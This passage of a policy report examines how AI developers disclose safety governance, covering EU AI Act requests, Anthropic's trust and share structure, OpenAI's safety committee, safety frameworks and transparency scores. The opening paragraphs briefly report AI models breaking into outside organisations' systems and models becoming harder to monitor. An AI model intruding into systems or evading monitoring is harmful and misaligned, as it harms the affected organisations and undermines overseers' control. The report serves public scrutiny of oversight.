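It sent its first formal requests three weeks later. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reported that they went to more than 30 developers. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) likewise reported dozens of companies. The questions covered safety, copyright and transparency, and developers of models with systemic risk received extra ones about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs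 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies.

The Commission's tone hardened after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

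The Commission's further questions in November also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a news story summarised by Uuk. Officials have not publicly mentioned asking who can overrule a safety committee or how its members are appointed. The November question about how the companies had changed their safety practices could elicit this information, but the answers are confidential. Campaign groups urged EU leaders, in an open letter to the European Council, to follow up the Commission's questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

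Staffing will limit how much the AI Office can do. The Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 in the safety team alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

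Campaigners also lack an obvious way to complain about a developer's Framework. The public complaint tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Only companies that build on the models can use the separate channel for complaints about model developers' duties. A campaign group can still write to the AI Office, preferably with a specific request, such as to check whether a signatory's published summary meets Measure 10.2. The office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently, and could use it to promote a common reading of the publication condition.

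The duties for general-purpose models have kept their original timetable. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company can't cite that delay as a reason to withhold its Framework. The Code itself could change sooner, since the experts behind the Safety and Security chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. A review in 2027 would give campaigners a chance to ask that the condition in Measure 10.2 be removed.

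### The ten items under EU law

The AI Act itself doesn't settle any of the ten items, so these verdicts apply to companies that signed the Safety and Security chapter. "Regulator only" means the AI Office can obtain the information, but the public may get a summary or nothing.

| Item | Verdict | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Founding document | Not required | A Framework that describes responsibilities, which need not include a body's charter |
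| 2. Members, appointment and removal | Slightly covered, regulator only | Which bodies or roles are responsible for systemic risk, but not who appoints or removes their members |
| 3. Financial interests and ties | Not required | Nothing on the shareholdings or outside interests of a body's members |
| 4. Decisions it can take or block | Partly required, regulator only | Who oversees risk and how the company decided to proceed with each released model, but no list of what a body can block |
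| 5. Information it must receive | Slightly covered | Access to information for those responsible for risk, and assurance reports to the overseeing body; no duty to publish the reporting rules |
| 6. Override, amendment and dissolution | Not required | How the company approves changes to its Framework, but not who can overrule or dissolve a body |
| 7. Staff and budget | Slightly covered | "Appropriate" resources, with no duty to report figures |
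| 8. Record of its use of power | Partly required, regulator only | Records of key decisions, available to the AI Office on request |
| 9. Employees' access | Encouraged | A published whistleblower policy and active internal channels, as examples of good practice; no guaranteed route to a governance body |
| 10. Outside verification | Slightly covered | Outside evaluation of models, and external assurance about risk management "as appropriate"; no outside check on a body's powers or independence |

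## What company, charity and securities law reveals

Older laws sometimes require a company to publish what the AI laws leave out, such as a safety board's founding document or the vote needed to dissolve it, because shareholders, donors and investors also need to know who controls an organisation. Anthropic filed the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust in October 2026 because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Critics had been asking for the agreement for about two years.

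### What each body of law makes public

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Anyone can buy a copy of a Delaware corporation's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. The certificate sets out the classes of shares, which directors each class elects and how the company can change those rules, so it can help with item 2 (members, appointment and removal) and item 6 (who can override or dissolve a body). The company's bylaws and shareholder contracts can stay private, even when the certificate relies on them.

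Both companies are also public benefit corporations. Delaware requires such a company to give its shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years, with the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress and an assessment of its success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws add those duties. Anthropic (2026) chose to publish a *Public Benefit Report* and promised a new one every year. The report assesses progress toward five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with two pages of commentary from the trust. Campaigners could ask the trustees to use those pages for item 8, the record of when a body used its powers or was overruled. OpenAI's yearly progress report, by contrast, is compulsory.

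American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. OpenAI's nonprofit must list its directors, its best-paid staff and its related companies on the form. It must also state whether it has written conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies, but it doesn't have to attach them. A charity that uses every extension can file more than ten months after its financial year ends, so the form is a poor guide to recent events.

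Before selling shares to the public, a company must file an S-1, which includes a prospectus for investors and, as exhibits, the company's charter, bylaws and important contracts. The company can first submit a draft confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had done this on 1 June, but the public could not read the filing until 26 October. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, but investors can sue the company, its directors and its underwriters over materially false statements. A description of a trust's powers in an S-1 therefore carries more legal risk than the same description in a blog post.

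### The supermajority that Anthropic did not state

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, described a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust would elect a growing number of directors, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's board had picked the first trustees, who would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The company did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business. Their purpose was to make most directors answerable to someone other than investors when a decision could affect all of society.

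Anthropic also disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company did not give the required percentage. It said only that the percentage would rise as the trust gained power, and that an experimental structure might need correcting.

Three people who had helped to design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers gave more detail that October. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, there were three ways to make an important change:

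- the trustees and the shareholders could agree to it;
- the trustees and the company's directors could agree to it, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board;
- a supermajority of shareholders could impose it alone.

The time limit on agreements with directors stops the trustees from using the board to expand their own powers once they choose most of its members.

The lawyers also said the trustees had the right to request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic could refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough of its shares for long enough, but the lawyers did not specify the required shareholding or holding period either.

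In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the public facts were consistent with shareholders being able to strip the trust of its power as soon as it displeased them. The threat alone could keep the trustees from objecting, so shareholders might never need to act on it. He asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, commit to announcing any change to the trust, and say which directors the trust had elected. If Anthropic would not publish the agreement, it could release only the percentages or let an auditor read the agreement and report on it.

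Stein-Perlman also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence, because he could hardly imagine how publishing a percentage would harm the company unless it made the trust look weak. Meta's experience supports his doubt that disclosure would do harm. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, publishes its trust agreement along with later amendments and a consolidated text. One amendment deletes a clause, and readers can see where it was.

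But there was also an innocent explanation for Anthropic's silence. The company's 2021 investment documents included an early version of the trust, and private companies routinely keep such documents confidential. In 2024, Anthropic did disclose that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so could not count toward a supermajority. That ruled out the two investors critics worried about most, but it did not show who held the votes.

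### What readers learned from the certificate

While the trust agreement stayed private, Stein-Perlman obtained several versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from Delaware and shared them online. Willison (2026) used them to show that Anthropic had changed its stated public benefit after 2021, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's long-term benefit.

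In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined a newer version of the certificate on 7 October 2026. Ordinary shareholders elected two of the seven directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. The trust was entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The certificate gave other shareholders no power to override the trust, so loops concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement. The certificate also mentioned an unpublished voting agreement, which might have limited the trust's choice of directors.

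The certificate was therefore good evidence of who elected the board, but it could not show how secure the trust's powers were. Loops called on Anthropic to publish both agreements and correctly guessed that the share sale might soon make some of these documents public. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

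The certificate also helped readers notice that the trust was not using all of its power. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had appointed, left the board in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. The trust's appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and under the certificate that loops read, the chief executive could break a tie. A right to elect most of the board gives less control while a seat is vacant, so a campaign should ask who holds each seat as well as who may fill it.

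### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
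| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which examined the final prospectus after the shares began trading in November, reports a board of seven. The trust elects four directors, and the general vote elects the other three. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so they can choose all three, and investors no longer fill a seat separately. Selling more shares to the public will not reduce the founders' percentage, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).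 If a majority of the founders still in the group cannot agree how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had already described the founders' special shares, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. The filing gave campaigners the exact percentage and a document they could quote.

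The trust can freely fill only three of its four board seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that the fourth is a "designated" seat. When the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. The founders can also fill three seats, so in a serious dispute the employees could decide which side has the majority.

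It therefore matters who sits on the nominating committee. Anthropic told investors that it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq exempts such companies from its usual requirement that independent directors oversee nominations. Anthropic may still choose independent directors, so a campaign should ask for the committee members' names and the rules on when the committee can challenge the trust.

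In the S-1, Anthropic also explains item 4, the decisions a body can take or block, more plainly than it had before. As Popular AI notes, the company states that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. If the chief executive wants to release a dangerous model, the trustees cannot stop the launch themselves. They would have to persuade the board to act or replace directors who refused, and replacing a director may take longer than launching a model.

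The filing is fairly complete on the trust's membership. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee, and they can renew their one-year terms without limit. The four trustees in October were Neil Buddy Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

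Outsiders can use the trustees' names to compare the trust with its original description. In 2023 Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Two of the first trustees, Jason Matheny and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had left by April 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust still looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Readers can now also debate individual trustees, such as Stubbs or Fontaine.

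### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic has filed its trust agreement with the SEC, where anyone can download it, so campaigns no longer need to ask the company to publish it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits, including the trust and founder agreements (Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2), five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement.

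Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. SEC rules allow a company to redact details that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. It would be hard to justify redacting the rules for changing the trust that elects most of the board on the grounds that they are immaterial.

Rijo's list does not include a separate agreement on the trustees' access to information and resources, although the company's lawyers described one in 2023. Its terms may be in the trust agreement or the stockholders' agreement. A campaigner should check both and, if neither contains the terms, ask for the separate agreement by name, because it would cover much of item 5, the information a body must receive.

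Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees, acting together, hold most of the power to override the trust, and he expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Campaigners can learn from this which groups matter, but not what percentage of each must agree, or whether the same vote can both change the trust and end it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement, the certificate and the related contracts all used one set of amendment rules in 2023. Those rules may no longer apply, so any demand should use the current thresholds in Exhibit 99.1 and the new charter.

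If the failsafe still depends on the general vote, the founders' new share means that no shareholder supermajority can form without them, because everyone else has only 49.9%, though they could not form one alone either. Outside investors who wanted to weaken the trust for profit would need the founders' help, which makes the trust safer from the threat critics described in 2024. But it is less safe from the company's own leaders, two of whom, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are both founders and directors.

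Employees are an unusual check on a safety body. They may understand the risks better than any shareholder, and some joined the company because of its mission. But management hires and promotes them, and many own shares that would lose value if the trust forced a long pause. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E voting stock if they go to work for a rival. This keeps competitors' staff out of the vote, but it also excludes some people who left because they disagreed with management and could now say so freely.

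Influence over Anthropic can come from contracts as well as votes. Rijo found two agreements that permanently give Dario Amodei the votes of shares held by charities. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers, whose shares carry no votes, have contractual rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. With these rights, a supplier could make a delay expensive without having a board seat. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic, but such pressure would not appear in the trust agreement anyway.

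The filing proved Stein-Perlman only partly right. Insiders can overrule the trust, which has no direct power over a launch, so Anthropic had something to gain from being vague. But the company rewrote its charter before the share sale, and the founders' special share did not exist in 2024, so the rules he suspected of being weak may have differed from the ones investors read in 2026. A fair test of his inference would require the percentages that applied when he wrote.

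### OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to OpenAI's restructuring because charity law lets them act on the public's behalf. Under the terms they published in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. When deciding safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission.

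The terms are most specific about the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. It can require the company to reduce a model's risks, and it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Without that last provision, executives could have answered any objection by saying the model had passed its tests. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power, although they have more formal control over who sits on their company's board than OpenAI's committee does.

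The terms also place the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can still observe the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive, which partly answers item 5. But if management doesn't tell the directors about a failed test, he won't learn of it this way either.

Anthropic filed the contract that creates its trust, but the trust has little direct authority over models. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but other parts of its authority depend on the unpublished board resolution and support agreement. Campaigners should ask Anthropic how its trustees could act in time, and ask OpenAI for both documents.

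An S-1 from OpenAI would probably settle some of this. In their 2026 requests, both Not For Private Gain and EyesOnOpenAI treated OpenAI's public offering as still to come. A prospectus would have to describe each class of shares and explain whether the nonprofit would keep control after the sale. But investors don't need to know how many people work for the safety committee to buy shares, so OpenAI might not attach the support agreement or the resolution.

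Campaigners may have little time to respond once a filing is public, because a company can keep its draft confidential until 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. In Anthropic's case, less than four weeks passed between the public filing and the completion of the sale. A group that wants the SEC to demand a particular document should write to the agency before the S-1 is public, as EyesOnOpenAI did.

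### AI developers inside listed groups

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, xAI belongs to SpaceX, and Meta develops its models within a company that mainly sells advertising, so their investors receive information about the whole group. Alphabet and Meta must name their directors, describe the board's committees and report who holds the votes. Anyone can therefore confirm that the founders control both companies through shares with extra votes. A founder with that much power could ultimately overrule an internal safety council, but the filings need not name the council or say whether it can delay a model. A change that a company making only AI would have to report may be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors. Large contracts can still be disclosed. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) says SpaceX's filing revealed that Anthropic was reportedly paying xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing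 power. Investors could learn about that contract with a competitor more easily than they could learn who at xAI approves a launch. A campaign aimed at one of these developers should name the AI unit in its request and ask who makes the final decision there. Otherwise, the company could answer by describing the parent's board.

### What investors do not need to know

Securities law is meant to help people decide whether to buy, sell or vote shares, so companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. That clearly includes who controls the company, but it usually doesn't include a safety committee's request for two more weeks of testing unless the delay is very expensive. Even then, the company could report that the product is late without mentioning the committee.

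The same purpose affects the tone of a prospectus. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's S-1 mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and treated most AI alignment problems as ordinary business problems. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Companies usually list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list of warnings is weak evidence of how they handle any one risk.

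Now that Anthropic is listed, it has four business days to announce that a director has left or that it has amended its charter. The rule on directors does not mention trustees, so a company could replace one quietly, although Anthropic did announce Bernanke's appointment to the trust on its website. The company would have to report a change to the trust agreement if it materially altered shareholders' rights, but the company would be the first to judge whether it did. Stein-Perlman's request for a promise to announce every change is therefore still worth making.

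Listed companies must also give employees a confidential way to report accounting problems to the board's audit committee. This channel need not cover reports about unsafe models, so it adds little to item 9. Audit requirements add little to item 10 either, because the outside auditor must check the financial statements but not how a safety trust works in practice.

Under Delaware law, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can also ask to inspect board minutes and the questionnaires that directors complete about their independence. Those records could help with items 3 and 8. But the company can insist on confidentiality, so a campaign group that bought a few shares might read the minutes and be unable to publish them.

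The table shows what each company had to disclose on each of the ten items under these older laws. "Not required" means no rule or agreement required the company to publish the information, although it may have volunteered some.

| Item | Anthropic: S-1 and exhibits | OpenAI: agreements and certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Founding document | Answered: trust agreement filed | Partly: terms public, board resolution private |
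| 2. Members, appointment and removal | Mostly answered: trustees, terms and appointments; check the agreement for early removal | Mostly answered for directors; less clear for the committee |
| 3. Financial interests and ties | Partly: holdings of directors, executives and large owners; trustees' outside interests not required | Partly: a conflict-of-interest policy must exist, but its details are private |
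| 4. Decisions it can take or block | Answered: elects and removes four of seven directors, with a check on one seat; no authority over daily management or strategy | Mostly answered: can halt a release; the scope of "safety and security" is undefined |
| 5. Information it must receive | Partly: advance notice of some actions; check the exhibits for the information agreement | Partly: the chair can observe the company's board; no published rule on reporting incidents |
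| 6. Override, amendment and dissolution | Answered in the trust agreement and charter, which set the current thresholds | Partly: votes for removing directors are public; rules for changing the committee's powers are not |
| 7. Staff and budget | Not required | Partly: a right to reasonable resources, without figures |
| 8. Record of its use of power | Not required | Not required |
| 9. Employees' access | Slightly: a confidential channel for accounting complaints | Not required |
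| 10. Outside verification | Slightly: liability for false statements, but no check on the trust's work | Regulator only: the attorneys general monitor compliance |

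## What companies have published so far

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two safety documents, one to comply with the law and one to set out their own policy. SB 53 obliges a company to follow only the first, so anyone judging a company's reply to a campaign needs to know which document the reply draws on.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, came out on 19 December 2025. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice that may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI (2026) also keeps two documents. On 28 May it published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, but it still treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation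 of its own approach. Google DeepMind appears to use one framework for both legal compliance and its own approach.

The split limits what California can enforce. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it would not breach SB 53's duty to follow its framework, although the state could still act if the company had misled the public. Gallagher objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's legal framework is much thinner than its voluntary policy, because the framework defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. Gallagher wrote the article for The Midas Project, one of the groups behind the August 2025 letter to OpenAI. One argument for the split is that a company may promise more when it can't be fined for breaking a promise, and Anthropic's voluntary policy does contain unusually detailed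 promises about governance.

OpenAI's legal framework is also the public summary of the document it keeps for the EU's Code of Practice. This confirms that a fuller version exists, so a campaign can ask what it adds about the people responsible for risk.

### Who decides, according to each framework

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine developers and found that five had published frameworks. The table covers those five. The table's entries for Meta and xAI follow the index's reviewers, and Anthropic's comes from its voluntary policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, including those of Microsoft and Amazon, which the index does not grade.

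| Company | Document and date | Who decides, and the role of the board or trust | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (voluntary), 8 July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the trust, which must both approve in one situation | Required in one situation or if the trust asks; a check of procedures about once a year |
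| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026; Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Leadership decides after advice from a Safety Advisory Group; the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees | Optional |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No person or body identified | Optional |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 8 April 2026 | The board has no power over deployment decisions | No audit mechanism |
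| xAI | Risk Management Framework, first full version August 2025 | No defined decision-maker or oversight body | No audit body |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards, which company leadership can approve or reject. OpenAI's legal framework omits this process and refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail, so the two documents have to be read together.

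OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also omits the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, which OpenAI accepted in its agreements with the attorneys general. The framework mentions the committee only once, as one of two bodies that will see material changes to the document. A campaign could ask OpenAI to add the power to the framework, which would make that power binding under SB 53.

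The second body is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU. OpenAI assigns this board to oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". A parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's directors, so campaigners should ask whether the Irish board could hold back a model that OpenAI's leaders in the United States had approved.

The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute could make this structural demand because OpenAI had published the rule allowing overrides. The institute also complained that outsiders still could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. A company that discloses a weak rule may attract sharper criticism than one that discloses no rule, which gives companies a reason to stay vague.

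### A procedure and a general assurance

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic's specialists draft it, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust. An employee's objection to the analysis should therefore reach the trustees even if the chief executive rejects it.

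The process changes if Anthropic relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, the claim that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models already pose similar dangers. The board and the trust must then both approve the report.

This approval right gives the trustees a more direct say than a reader of Anthropic's S-1 would expect, since the company told investors that the trust had no authority over daily management. But it is much weaker than a veto over launches. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model, and a report may cover models that customers are already using. The policy also doesn't make the trust responsible for deciding when a marginal risk argument matters enough to require its approval. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, even without its consent.

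The governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is three sentences long. It calls the company's governance structure "well-established and comprehensive", says responsibilities are clearly allocated "across all levels of the organization", and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a staff member of the research group GovAI, objects that the section doesn't tell readers who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

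Both descriptions appear to satisfy SB 53's wording on internal governance. Anthropic's would do so easily if its legal framework contained the same procedure. Google's is a closer case, but reviews and escalation procedures are "practices", and the company links them to implementing the framework in nearly the same words as the statute. California set no minimum level of detail, so Google would have a good defence. From 1 January 2027, Google's three sentences will be harder to defend under New York's stricter wording.

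In a separate report on its responsibility work, Google (2026) states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. It also describes an AGI Futures Council that includes Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Google therefore can't reasonably claim that naming the Launch Review forum in its framework would reveal a secret. A campaign can now ask who sits on the forum, whether any member can block a release and who can overrule the forum's decision.

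### Disclosure that no law requires

Whistleblowing policies are the clearest case of companies publishing more than they have to. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. A year earlier, only OpenAI had published its full policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had given the institute some details or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The other five companies had not published a policy.

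Anthropic's reporting process covers all its staff, not just the safety employees whom SB 53 protects most strongly, but it deals only with breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises that staff can report to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, but the policy doesn't require the same updates for the trust.

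The published policies explain how to make a report better than they explain what happens next. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited them with anonymous channels and some protection against retaliation. But even the leading companies scored zero or close to it on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. The reviewers also thought Meta's reasonable policy meant less because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company.

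Anthropic has also made the most specific promises about outside review. It commits to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This comes close to item 10, outside verification, because a reviewer could confirm that the trustees had received the reports and feedback due to them. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result, so a campaign should ask it to do so.

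Different outsiders would review the Risk Reports themselves. In April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request such a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company has said that reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic for business. Reviewers may publish their criticisms, including of how the company treated them, if they protect confidential information. These conditions are stricter than Illinois's rules for auditors, which don't mention dependence on one client. But Anthropic describes these reviews as an experiment and requires them only in limited circumstances.

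At other companies, outside review mostly means testing models. The Future of Life Institute found almost no truly independent review of developers' safety evaluations, partly because companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay the evaluators. In the institute's survey, OpenAI acknowledged that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other developer explained how its outside tests related to internal use. When outside tests finish that late, a governance committee can't use the results to prevent the internal use.

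### Changes since the laws took effect

Companies have disclosed somewhat more about governance since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it is hard to tell how much of this the law caused. Google's April framework most strongly suggests that the law had an effect. It was the first version to include a section on governance structure, and the section's wording closely follows the statute. OpenAI described its May framework as a response to California and EU rules.

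Anthropic's April changes went beyond SB 53 by involving a trust in external reviews, which the law doesn't require. Anthropic also goes further than the law by keeping every version of its policy since 2023 online, with marked-up comparisons for several updates.

Public access to old versions of the frameworks helps outsiders see when companies weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases citing what competitors might do. Because a company can disclose more about its decisions while committing to less, a campaigner who reads only the newest framework could miss the weaker promise.

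Cooperation with outside graders has not clearly improved. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five developers took part in the institute's survey for its winter 2025 edition. Five also answered the next survey, sent in April 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. Participation is voluntary, and SB 53 gives companies no reason to answer.

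### Redactions in practice

Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's framework has visible redactions. The companies never wrote the missing facts about authority into the documents, so SB 53's duty to explain redactions doesn't cover these omissions. A request for an "unredacted framework" would probably produce the same text.

Redactions matter more for Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic gives four main reasons for removing material: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is not exhaustive. Legal obligations include contracts with third parties, so they could cover confidentiality promised to an investor or supplier. None of the four reasons would normally justify hiding who approved a report, especially since the policy already identifies the two officials who must approve it.

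Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, although it warns that many justifications will be very general. It must also share the full report with at least 200 employees. It must obtain an external review if the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the redactions leave outside researchers unable to judge the overall risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that a report meets the redaction test.

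The external reviewer sees nearly everything and publishes an opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable. Companies could do the same with governance records they can't publish in full. For example, a reviewer could read an account of a blocked launch and confirm that the company had removed only details of an unreleased product.

### What the transparency scores count

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose across 100 indicators. Seven of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Companies that wrote their own reports could add information that the researchers might not have found.

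Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 on its transparency index, down from 58 in the previous edition in May 2024. The two editions covered different groups of companies, so the drop doesn't show that each company became more secretive. The index was also published before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show how companies responded to the law, and the models it examined, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are now old.

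xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored only 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* explains that they disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduced those risks. The same analysis found that all 13 companies shared little or nothing about their environmental and social impact. These are serious gaps, but they mainly concern how companies build and use models. A company could raise its score considerably by publishing its energy use and data sources without explaining who can dismiss its safety committee.

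The AI Safety Index deals more directly with governance. For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June and organised them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, on a scale where 4.3 is an A+. No company scored above a C+ overall.

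| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

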